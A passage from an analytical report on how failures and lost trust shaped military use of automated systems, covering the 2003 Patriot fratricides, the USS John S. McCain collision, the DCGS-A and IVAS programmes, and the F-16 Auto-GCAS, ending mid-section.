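The battery then queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded that code into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had little idea what else was in the air.

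The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft. The inquiry says the crew had about a minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. A well-trained crew could question a classification in a minute, but in ten seconds they could do little except accept or reject it.

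US Central Command found no negligence by the crew and attributed the misidentification to the transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the crew's training, the rules for opening fire and the route that planners had given returning aircraft, so trust was only part of the problem. A laboratory test of the software wouldn't have revealed the missing code or radios, although an operational test that copied a hurried deployment might have.

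### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a further check before Patriot fired. They kept the system in automatic mode, but units put their launchers on standby so that it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, this arrangement was in place on 2 April, when Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk.

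Near Karbala, Patriot displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to interference with the radars. The television reporter Robert Riggs had been embedded with the battalion. Unnamed Army sources later told him that several batteries had appeared to be tracking the missile that night and that the computer had predicted it would land on one of them, called Echo (Riggs, *Blue On Blue*, 2004).

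The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's control centre, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so making a launcher ready was enough to fire it. The officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. Riggs reports that the crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

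The interceptors were PAC-3s, a new type that steers with its own seeker in the last part of its flight. Hawley believes that the seeker searched for the ballistic missile, found nothing and locked on to White's aircraft. In his 2007 report, he said instead that Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which is also what the sources told Riggs. The battalion's data recorders weren't working, so it may be impossible to settle which account is right. If the later one is, software that was better at telling aircraft from missiles might not have saved White, because the track that triggered the launch didn't come from his aircraft.

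The standby arrangement shows how a response to lost trust can fail. It didn't cause the launch, since a launcher already at ready in automatic mode would have fired at the same false track. But it led people to think they had a safeguard, when an order to ready the launchers could now set off a launch. In semi-automatic mode, that order would have been harmless.

The official investigation attributed the shootdown to operators at two batteries (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). An Army board also recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the interceptors after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

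### Two in 11 or two in 41,000

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were fratricides. CBS News counts 12 engagements, three of them with friendly aircraft. In the third, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery before the battery could fire.

In the public summary of a classified report, the Defense Science Board (2005) judged that Patriot certainly intercepted eight of the nine Iraqi missiles and probably intercepted the ninth. It called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It also noted that coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for each missile that Patriot engaged. Two losses in that many flights is about one in 20,500.

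Both figures are correct, and they explain why the system could look excellent in testing and still frighten pilots. Even a very low error rate produces accidents when nearly every aircraft is friendly. To be 95% confident that fewer than one flight in 20,500 would end in a shootdown, testers would need to observe about 61,000 flights without one, which is more than any test programme could afford.

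But testers could have gotten useful numbers much sooner by counting false missile tracks, or the times a crew came close to firing on one, instead of waiting for shootdowns. Riggs reports that Patriot radars showed hundreds of false tracks during the war. Evaluators of other rare failures could also count the common errors that lead up to them.

### From over-trust to fear

The British inquiry found that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory for help because he saw an "absolute trust in automation" among operators. The laboratory's researchers concluded that misuse of the automation had contributed to both shootdowns.

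Riggs's reporting complicates this. Before the invasion, soldiers in Kuwait were seeing false missiles on their screens. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran into the battalion's operations centre shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. The battalion's commander demanded an explanation. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice. When a neighbouring battery engaged the first Iraqi missile, one of its soldiers initially wondered whether the missile was real.

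These soldiers didn't trust Patriot blindly, but the rules for opening fire stayed the same. An army can build trust into a system's settings, training and procedures, and that trust remains there after individual operators have begun to doubt the system. A questionnaire might have shown trust falling among soldiers whose unit was still set up to fire automatically.

The loss of trust after the shootdowns was clearest among aircrew, who did not operate Patriot but had to fly past it. In his last e-mail home, White named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns, according to UPI (2003). Many allied pilots believed Patriot endangered them more than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile, wrote the historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact* (2021). One F-16 pilot said the Patriots "scared the Hell out of us", according to the website Trench Art.

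The F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery on 24 or 25 March (accounts differ), after detecting that a radar had locked on. The pilot may have taken it for an Iraqi system, so the attack, which injured nobody, isn't clear evidence of distrust. Counting this incident, three friendly aircraft came into conflict with Patriot in under two weeks. Joseph Cirincione, who had led a congressional investigation of Patriot's record in 1991, said the Army should have stood the system down after the first shootdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

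Some crews also stopped trusting the system, and their doubts may have saved lives. On the night White died, another battery's display showed the F/A-18 leading his flight as a ballistic missile too. Riggs's sources say officers there held fire despite orders to launch, because they had more time and wanted to check the flight data. The next day, Echo saw 15 missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with its battalion and was free to fire, but its officers didn't trust the display enough to do so. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft, in which case these officers' trust in the system was calibrated.

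### The Air Force takes over the trigger

Patriot units operate under the Air Force's control, but before the shootdowns a battalion could fire without higher approval. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force withdrew that authority, even for self-defence, and required specific approval from an Air Force controller for each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so Hawley judged that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. US Patriots fired nothing more in that war, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles for them to shoot down.

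The Air Force restricted missile defence after Patriot had hit aircraft, even though Patriot had intercepted all or nearly all of the missiles it engaged. A narrower rule forbidding only attacks on aircraft would not have saved either aircraft, because both crews thought they were dealing with a missile. The Defense Science Board says that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. Because Patriot had misclassified the aircraft as missiles, the Air Force couldn't separate the tasks it did well from those it did badly.

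In January 2017, almost 14 years after the F/A-18's loss, Hawley wrote that similar restrictions remained and that the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot. If D, the time lost after a failure, includes time under restrictions, then D was very large in this case, and nearly any test that prevented that loss of time would have been worth the delay.

However, lost trust doesn't account for all of those years of restriction. Air forces have other reasons to control who fires into airspace full of their own aircraft. *Who Goes There*, a 1993 study of friendly fire, had already described the danger of fratricide as the main constraint on some air defence tactics. Hawley doesn't say how often the approval rule delayed a shot after 2003, or whether the Air Force would have dropped the rule if Patriot's accuracy had improved enough. The restriction's effect on what Patriot could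 do in most of those years is unknown.

### What the Army repaired

In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley describes the main technical fix, a control called Weapon Safe that replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby. With Weapon Safe on, the system doesn't fire until an operator explicitly consents to engage a particular track. This lets crews check a track again before firing, and an order to ready the launchers no longer sets off an attack.

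Unlike the apologies and promises in the laboratory experiments, Weapon Safe reduced how much the operators had to trust the machine. They could keep using Patriot's radar and computer without a classification leading straight to a launch. This may be the most practical kind of trust repair for a distrusted system whose errors engineers cannot quickly remove. However, it slows firing, and Hawley accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot.

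The Army also added oversight to the firing process, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught new operators how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change may have been the Army's acceptance that Patriot could be wrong. The British inquiry's reviewer recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and a check of each aircraft's transponder after take-off.

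Training remained the weakest part of the response to the shootdowns. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) wanted crews to learn to handle unreliable automation, in addition to their existing drills. Hawley's team later demonstrated such training with an operational unit, with good results. Units gained access to new training equipment, but the Army did not adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. In 2017 Hawley wrote that courses were still not much longer and that the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient.

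Later tests gave the Army ample evidence that the problem remained. In 2006 it tested new software meant to fix many of the faults from the war. According to Hawley, fratricides in the simulated battles, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". His team came under enormous pressure to support the software's release, on the promise that fixes would come later. The request for release mostly left out the problems with operators and training.

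The test was also limited. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported that the Army had only one suitable simulator, so it could not properly evaluate how a whole battalion performed. This was a serious gap, since the false track in 2003 had looked convincing partly because several batteries seemed to confirm it. A subsequent DOT&E report describes the first test to link two simulators and combine the pictures from two batteries. In that test, Patriot performed better than before against some threats and worse against others.

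The pattern continued with later versions. DOT&E warned that problems found in testing one software version could affect the next if the Army didn't correct them. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events didn't follow the test script and crews faced something new.

Patriot's faults were only partly fixed, so the caution behind the years of restriction was at least partly justified. The experiments on trust repair, by contrast, tested whether users would return to a machine that worked again. The Patriot case therefore provides little evidence about how quickly an air force would trust a system again once engineers had really repaired it.

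### Warnings before the war

The shootdowns didn't surprise the people who had studied Patriot most closely. In 1992, Hawley wrote an unpublished paper about the risks of automation in air defence and urged the Army to be cautious with the automatic mode. After the war, a senior technician on the investigating team told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened. This praise is second-hand, and Hawley says such research predicts the kinds of error well but their timing and number poorly. Other sources confirm that the Army had plenty of warning.

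| When | What testers or units had seen |
|---|---|
| Early 1990s | "Very high" rates of fratricide in tests, according to a 1996 Pentagon report quoted by CBS News |
| 1997 | Friendly fire by Patriots with simulated missiles in an exercise |
| March 2000 | Two cases of Patriot targeting friendly aircraft in an exercise |
| April 2002 | More simulated attacks on friendly forces |
| Before the 2003 invasion | False missile tracks at a battery in Jordan |

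US Joint Forces Command confirmed the 2000 and 2002 incidents to Boese. CBS News reported that in one exercise, a Patriot would have destroyed four F-16s flying in formation if its missiles had been real. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Army, in its lessons from the war, said too few aircraft had been positively identified in earlier tests and exercises in the region. The Defense Science Board found the same weakness in the encrypted transponder system and was puzzled that no one had ever been determined enough to fix it.

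Some of the testing had been realistic enough to reveal the problem. Philip Coyle, who ran the Pentagon's operational test office from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that the priority had been hitting targets and that friendly fire got less attention and money. Hawley's review of old test reports found that officials often set aside crews' poor performance as a training problem to fix later, then mostly never fixed it. They assumed that operators would catch the software's classification errors but never tested whether operators could.

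One cause was how the Army handled test results. If a test found a fault in the equipment, the programme manager had to plan a fix before the Army would release the system, and an independent evaluator tracked its progress. If the fault lay in training or procedures, the evaluator could only inform the commands responsible, which did not have to reply. The Army could have changed this rule to learn more from the same tests, without any additional testing.

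Some of the missed warnings came from units in the field. According to an internal Army report cited by Riggs, nobody passed on the experience of the battery in Jordan to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and doing so could have reduced the problem. In early 2003 the Army had the kind of early failures that Hegseth values, but it did not learn from them.

Testing may have added to the excess trust. Shortly before the invasion, Brigadier General Howard Bromberg, who commanded the Army's air and missile defence forces there, told Riggs that he was comfortable with the new interceptor because of its many test shots. The Los Angeles Times counted only four operational tests of it, in which two of seven interceptors destroyed their targets outright. Three people died because the system aimed at the wrong targets, a fault that test shots reveal little about because they measure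 whether an interceptor hits what it is aimed at.

In terms of the break-even condition, the tests barely lowered the chance of a disastrous failure but still gave commanders confidence. More tests of the same kind would have taken longer and might have strengthened that confidence. The Army lacked someone with the authority to change the rules, training and software in response to the findings.

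### A lesson from the Navy

In a Patriot battery, two people in a van had been responsible for deciding and firing. Hawley reports that, as part of its solution, the Army tried out a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion's command post, which would take over the firing decision from the van and its link to battalion headquarters. The Army thus implicitly recognised that two people were no longer enough. The new center was modelled on the Navy's Aegis radar and weapon control system, which combines information in a ship's combat information centre.

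The new centre had to give a clearer picture of the sky and still allow decisions within seconds. The 2006 test was a poor way to find out whether it did, because the unit's training had gone badly. Evaluators couldn't tell whether weak results came from the centre or from people who had not learned to use it.

The Navy's history is a reason not to expect too much from a larger control room. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Hawley points out that specialists discussed the disaster widely, but that the Army's assessments of how people worked with Patriot never mentioned it. The Army had almost 15 years to learn from the Navy's failure before its own shootdowns.

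Hawley also thinks an organisation's habits matter as much as its equipment. He gives nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks as examples of organisations that stay wary even after long periods without trouble, and says Patriot units did not meet that standard. His work suggests that crews need more time in the job and more practice with unexpected situations than the Army gave them. It doesn't establish that the Navy handled automated air defence better overall, because his examples don't include Aegis crews.

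### Patriot stayed in service

The shootdowns didn't stop the Army from using Patriot. About 50 batteries took part in the war, according to the Los Angeles Times, at a cost of up to $225 million each. Even if some cost less, coalition forces had billions of dollars' worth of Patriot equipment in the theatre, and military planners saw no better option for years to come. A post-war report described by the Arms Control Association called for a more mobile Patriot that could keep up with advancing troops, a sign that the system still had support.

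The Defense Science Board expected Patriot to remain the main defence while a new system, MEADS, gradually replaced it by about 2015. But the Pentagon decided not to field MEADS, according to DOT&E, and kept upgrading Patriot. In February 2013, nearly a decade after the shootdowns, American and other NATO Patriot batteries were guarding southern Turkey during the Syrian civil war.

Whether the case supports the claim about adoption therefore depends on what counts as adoption. The shootdowns caused almost no delay in the Army's owning and deploying Patriot, but for nearly 14 years, and perhaps longer, Patriot units needed the Air Force's approval to fire. Buyers might likewise keep an AI system that has no good substitute, while the people it endangers insist on tighter control.

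Heeding the tests probably wouldn't have kept the automatic mode in wide use, either. Officials who took the 1997 to 2002 exercises seriously would probably have told crews to approve each shot, narrowed the criteria for anti-radiation missiles and held batteries back until their communications worked. Some of these measures would have restricted the system earlier. That might have slowed Patriot's response to the nine Iraqi missiles, and the Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks could require largely automatic fire.

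But those restrictions would have been much lighter than the one the Air Force imposed. A battery can still defend itself if its crew must approve each shot, but it may not fire in time if it has to wait for a distant controller. Acting on the tests might therefore have saved the lives of three airmen and left Patriot crews freer to fire.

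## Other military systems that users rejected or restricted

The Army had no good substitute for Patriot, so the most anyone could do was restrict it. Users of three other American systems had alternatives. Intelligence analysts could ask for a commercial program, a destroyer's captain could switch off much of the automation, and infantry soldiers could keep the night vision goggles they already had. None of the three systems depended on modern AI, but each introduced new software into a job its users already knew how to do.

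### The Army's intelligence software and its commercial rival

The Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A) gathers intelligence from more than 700 sources so that analysts can search it and try to predict what an enemy will do. In January 2012 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, judged a new version mature enough to enter production, based on a laboratory test that didn't reproduce field conditions. The Army tested the software in a realistic field set-up that May and June, and in October DOT&E (2012) judged it not effective, not suitable and not survivable.

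The Army's own testers were slightly less critical. Major General Genaro Dellarocco, who led the Army's test command, called the software "effective with significant limitations" in a memo obtained by The Washington Times (2012). GAO found workstation failures, poor reliability and trouble moving work between networks with different levels of secrecy (quoted in The Washington Times, 2013). Basic training took 80 hours, and soldiers still found the system hard to use.

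Some units at war wanted Palantir software that tracked the positions of roadside bombs. According to Inside Defense, critics accused the Army of withholding it from units that had asked for it. The Army also ordered its testers to destroy a report based on a survey of Palantir users, and replaced it with a less favourable one. In written answers to The Blaze (2014), the Army said an investigation had found no improper attempt to promote DCGS-A, its own intelligence system, and that the aim had been to describe Palantir's strengths and weaknesses properly.

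The disputed report dates from April 2012, before the failed field test, so these units were judging the system they already had rather than reacting to the test. Not everyone shared their view. That December, The Washington Times (2012) quoted Colonel Dave Pendall, who had been a division's intelligence officer in Afghanistan, as telling reporters that DCGS-A had met his requirements.

After the failed test, the Army removed the part of the software that handled top-secret material, and the Pentagon approved full deployment of the rest, according to DOT&E (2014). Engineers restored the removed part in a second release, which did better in testing and reached units in February 2016, three years and eight months after the failed test. Units could use the reduced version for part of that time.

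Soldiers still didn't like the system. DOT&E (2015) reported that users rated its usability "low-marginal", and The Washington Times (2016) reported that soldiers at war consistently complained about its ease of use. DOT&E (2016) considered the system suitable only if the Army trained users intensively and kept retraining them, because they soon lost the necessary skills. Low usage figures could therefore mean that analysts had forgotten how to use the system, rather than that they distrusted it.

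A direct comparison might have shown whether Palantir's software was better, but in 2013 the Army and the test office hadn't agreed on what the test should include, according to DOT&E (2013). Palantir instead changed the outcome with a 2016 lawsuit, winning a ruling that the Pentagon must consider commercial products before building its own, as reported in Defense Daily's *Landmark Ruling Gives Palantir Second Shot At Providing Army's Data Management System*. In 2018 the Army hired both Palantir and Raytheon to supply the first part of a replacement. Soldiers were to take part in a "test-fix-test" phase, according to C4ISRNET's *The Army turns to a former legal opponent*.

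The Army later chose Palantir alone for the second part. But according to DOT&E (2023), in developmental tests after the award the programme office couldn't satisfactorily show that the new software could take in intelligence data, put it into a common form and connect related items. Some of the difficulty evidently came from the task itself, and switching to the supplier some users preferred did not remove it.

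### Touch screens on the USS John S. McCain

In 2008 the Navy hired Northrop Grumman to build a new bridge system for its destroyers, with touch screens for steering and speed, so that as few as three sailors could navigate the ship. According to a 2019 ProPublica investigation by Miller, Rose and colleagues, the system kept reporting steering faults, mostly false alarms, after technicians installed it on the USS John S. McCain in 2016. In August 2017 alone it issued 63 alerts.

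Commander Alfredo Sanchez, the ship's captain, came to distrust the system and often ordered the crew to use a backup manual mode with less automation. He had discussed the system with two other captains, and all three thought its automated functions were too complex for crowded waters.

Early on 21 August, near Singapore, Sanchez switched to backup mode after another false alarm. In normal mode, steering control passes from one station to another only after sailors at both press a button. In backup mode, one station can take control by itself, so that sailors elsewhere can steer if an attack destroys the bridge.

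About 45 minutes later, Sanchez split control of steering and speed between two sailors. During the change, someone accidentally moved steering control to the wrong station, and the helmsman thought the steering had failed. The controls for the two propellers were also no longer linked, so when a sailor tried to slow the ship, only one propeller slowed. The ship swung left into the path of an oil tanker. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

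This is unusually direct evidence of distrust changing how someone used a military system. Distrust led the captain to use the new system in a way that removed a safeguard, but it didn't delay adoption, because the technicians had already taken out the old controls. Habit also played a part. Sanchez told investigators that the crew had been comfortable in backup mode since the sea trials.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, put more weight on training. *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as poor oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It lists the use of backup mode as a contributing factor.

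The board also found that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely and that the sailors on the bridge were acutely fatigued, according to the list of findings published by PassageMaker. The steering hadn't malfunctioned, and the crew would probably have avoided the collision if they had pressed an emergency override button. Miller and colleagues report that the chief petty officer responsible for teaching sailors to use the system had less than an hour of instruction on it.

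The warnings before the collision came from ships in service. In 2014 Navy officials found that one component malfunctioned if it tracked more than 150 vessels, and they told sailors to delete some before reaching that number. Technicians sometimes disabled the touch screens so that accidental taps wouldn't move the rudder. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the Navy's shipbuilding programmes, later said that there was no particular specification for bridge design. Testers therefore probably had no clear standard for rejecting this bridge.

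After the collision, the Navy surveyed its crews. Galinis said in USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) that the request for physical throttles was "probably the number-one feedback from the fleet". The NTSB pointed out in its report, quoted by Task & Purpose, that physical throttles make it easier to tell whether both propellers are turning at the same speed. The Navy planned to install the first set in summer 2020, after fully testing the change. Refitting 32 existing destroyers would take seven years.

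Destroyers with touch screens stayed at sea in the meantime, and the Navy kept both the contractor and its plan to put the bridge system on more than 60 ships. The crews' dislike led to a slow and expensive redesign but not to a general halt in use. The survey predates the new throttles, so it can't show whether sailors trusted the redesigned bridge more than the old one.

### Ten thousand headsets in storage

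The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) is a goggle, developed with Microsoft, that displays maps, sensor images and other information in a soldier's line of sight. The Army intended to equip more than 100,000 soldiers with it and had soldiers try prototypes from early on. In December 2020 the Pentagon let the Army buy up to 10,000 headsets, provided it fixed the problems soldiers had already found, according to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*. After further trials in April and July 2021, the Army postponed its main operational demonstration from September 2021 to May and June 2022 to allow time for fixes.

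Before that demonstration, the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that the Army had surveyed soldiers after each trial but had never decided what level of acceptance would be good enough. The auditors warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion, the contract's ceiling, on equipment soldiers might not want to use. Programme officials had told them that soldiers wouldn't use IVAS unless they loved it and found it greatly helped them do their job.

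The Army's acquisition chief replied that soldiers had also been slow to accept night vision goggles, machine guns and motor transport. The objection is reasonable because a poor first impression can be wrong. This can be checked by measuring whether people do their job better with the equipment they dislike. If they do, they may come to accept it with training and time.

In the 2022 demonstration of the IVAS headset, an infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its existing equipment, and was more successful with the existing equipment. On one live-fire range, soldiers using IVAS hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, headache or eyestrain. Their distrust matched the headset's performance, so reassurance wouldn't have been a sensible remedy.

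The Army bought the headsets anyway. It planned to field 5,000 with better reliability and 5,000 that also had a better low-light sensor. The programme never operationally tested the second group, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Almost 10,000 headsets are now obsolete and in storage. In Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them* (2026), an Army spokesperson said the decision not to field them came after the purchase was complete.

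GAO says the third version didn't adequately fix the problems users reported with low-light performance and weight. But the Army says its sensor and reliability improved enough, and that the version was too expensive to produce in quantity. Soldiers have used some of these prototypes on the Mexican border, and the Army is using them to help design a successor. After seven years of development and about $1.8 billion, the infantry still relies on its older equipment.

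Testing gave the Army clear warnings in time to stop, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped much. Funding may explain the purchase better than ignorance of the headset's problems. The acquisition chief told the auditors that the Army had based the number of headsets on the funding available when it approved fielding. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), which lists IVAS as an example of waste, says the Pentagon has an incentive to commit funds quickly so that other programmes don't get them.

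### How much of this was distrust?

Users complained about all three systems, but their complaints had different effects.

| | DCGS-A | McCain's bridge system | IVAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users did | Some units asked for Palantir | The captain often used backup mode | Soldiers in tests preferred existing equipment |
| Time lost | 3 years 8 months before a full version worked, with a reduced version in use for part of it | No general halt; about 3 years to the first planned repair | No general fielding after 7 years |
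| Warning from tests | Yes, but after earlier versions were in use | None documented; warnings came from ships | Yes, before fielding |
| Whether trust returned | Complaints continued after the system passed | Unknown | Not for the headsets in storage |

The argument about trust applies most clearly when users avoid a system more than its performance justifies, or keep avoiding it after engineers have fixed it. DCGS-A comes closest to the second case, because soldiers kept complaining after testers judged it effective. But their complaint that it was hard to use was still true. They could also compare it with a rival product, and a system that is tolerable on its own may seem poor beside a better one.

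Distrust affected behaviour on the McCain, but more training might have prevented the collision even if the captain had distrusted the system just as much. Better training might also have shown him what he gave up by choosing backup mode. Poor performance and high cost are enough to explain why the Army didn't field the IVAS headsets, even if soldiers' trust suffered no lasting damage.

These cases therefore provide little evidence that users who see a system fail in the field won't return to it once it works. They provide better evidence that systems should be tested realistically with ordinary users. DCGS-A seemed ready for production in the laboratory, but soldiers in the field showed a few months later that it wasn't.

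### Whether the fault lies in how the military buys software

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that software contributes to military accidents largely because of the way the Pentagon buys it. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials write down the requirements, and contractors then design, build, test and deliver the software in that order. Operators have little say until the test, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents in which 70% to 90% of the decisions that affected safety were made at the concept stage.

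According to Ding, late feedback from operators makes accidents more likely in three ways. Designers produce confusing controls because they don't know how people will use them under stress. They also miss weaknesses that an experienced operator might have noticed. When operators finally report a danger, the programme has little time or money left to correct it.

Before the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, its crew reported that the plane was descending towards them when it was climbing. The ship's Aegis display showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so sailors had to work that out during combat by comparing readings. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, had argued for an indicator that would show this. He told Ding that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

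Ding contrasts this explanation with two older ones. According to normal accidents theory, complex, fast-moving systems will sooner or later fail through combinations of events nobody could foresee. Researchers who study high reliability organisations reply that some organisations avoid accidents through experienced staff and a habit of learning from mistakes. Ding accepts that both explain part of the McCain collision, in which a tired, poorly trained crew was navigating one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. But the danger of touch-screen throttles was predictable, because they went against design principles held by the Navy's own specialists in how people use machines. The programme hadn't consulted those specialists.

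Ding also warns that military accident boards tend to avoid blaming senior procurement officials. The Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times and never names RCA, the company that developed Aegis. This is a good reason to be cautious about official findings of operator error. However, the NTSB, which isn't part of the military, also identified training and procedures as the main problem on the McCain, and said the design made errors more likely.

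Ding contrasts these systems with the work of Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that writes software in short cycles with frequent user feedback. Its planning tool scheduled flights during the August 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when the United States and its partners flew out more than 120,000 people. The tool began to fail under the load, and within 12 hours the team had made several fixes with users' help. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission, that an error would have done less harm than in the other cases, and that the method may not suit systems such as nuclear command and control.

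If Ding is right, a long operational test at the end of development is a poor way to speed adoption. It adds delay and finds faults that are too expensive to fix, so the chance of failure barely falls. Testing early designs with a few operators would take less time and prevent more failures. Hegseth's preference for rapid iteration is partly similar, but he would have whole units discover many of the faults.

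IVAS is a difficult case for the theory. Soldiers tried the headset repeatedly from its early prototypes on, and GAO lists its software approach as agile, which usually means working in short cycles with users. It failed anyway, because the programme collected soldiers' complaints without adequately correcting the design. Ding's argument is mainly about software, and the failure may be partly explained by the fact that a headset's weight is much harder to change than code. But early feedback evidently isn't enough unless someone can stop the purchase when the feedback is bad.

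### Cases chosen because they failed

People usually choose cases like these because something went wrong. This makes them useful for learning how a failure happens, but not for estimating how often testing prevents one.

To tell whether testing prevents rejection, one has to count the systems users accepted as well as those they rejected. Suppose armed forces field 200 systems after little testing and 100 after thorough testing, and users reject one in ten of each. Testing makes no difference in this example, but two-thirds of the 30 rejected systems had little testing, so someone who looked only at those 30 might conclude that testing prevents rejection.

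Ding's accident cases have a similar problem. If most military software comes from the waterfall method, as Ding says, then most accidents involving software will involve waterfall software, whether or not the method caused them. Kessel Run offers one comparison, but a stronger test would also include waterfall software that worked safely for years and software developed in short cycles that failed. The cases are still a fair test of rival explanations for the same accident, since Ding chose them partly because other scholars had used them to support the older theories.

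According to GAO's 2026 assessment, the Navy had deployed 11 Triton surveillance drones in their current configuration by early 2026, before operational testing was complete. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the Navy had deployed Tritons with unresolved technical problems. But the programme office says the drone has largely met its monthly mission requirements for the past year and has received more than 20 software updates since 2023. The office has an interest in reporting success, and flight hours don't measure trust. Still, Triton's history looks more like early fielding followed by repair than like rejection.

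The same assessment describes how testing caught problems in the Army's Precision Strike Missile before full-rate production. The missile failed in the first phase of its initial operational testing, which contributed to a six-month delay in the decision on full-rate production. Officials say they have since overcome the failures. People who argue for testing are asking armed forces to accept delays like this one, though such delays are unlikely to become case studies.

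Some failures also go unrecorded. A Navy database of problems with major ship systems contained no reports mentioning the McCain's bridge system until 2018, the year after the collision, according to Miller and colleagues. Crews had coped by rebooting it, disabling screens and deleting tracks. If the ship had reached Singapore safely, its captain's distrust might never have become public. Other systems may have lost their users' trust without anyone recording it, so the known cases could understate how common disuse is.

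More recent accidents will probably enter the debate too. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, lists several friendly-fire losses, including a Navy F/A-18 that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down in December 2024. Such a loss gives pilots reason to worry, as the Patriot shootdowns did. But Toropin doesn't report that sailors stopped relying on the cruiser's systems, that commanders restricted them or that any programme slowed. Without such evidence, the shootdown shows the danger of misidentifying aircraft, but not how lost trust affects adoption.

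## The F-16 collision avoidance system and its long testing

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 when a crash into the ground is seconds away, steers the aircraft clear, and then returns control to the pilot. Testers worked hard to make sure it wouldn't interrupt pilots needlessly, and pilots generally trusted it once it reached their squadrons, as one would expect if testing preserves trust. But the U.S. Air Force took 30 years to field the system, and people died in crashes it might have prevented.

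### How the system works

Engineers designed Auto-GCAS to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, distracted, or unconscious from a hard turn. Ground collisions account for about half of F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL).

Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, explain how the software works. It uses the navigation system to place the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, then compares the aircraft's predicted path with a profile of the ground ahead, drawn from the map. If the path is about to meet the ground, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot gets control back as soon as the danger has passed.

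In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) recount in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned of the altitude, and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, Auto-GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

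### Why pilots resisted it

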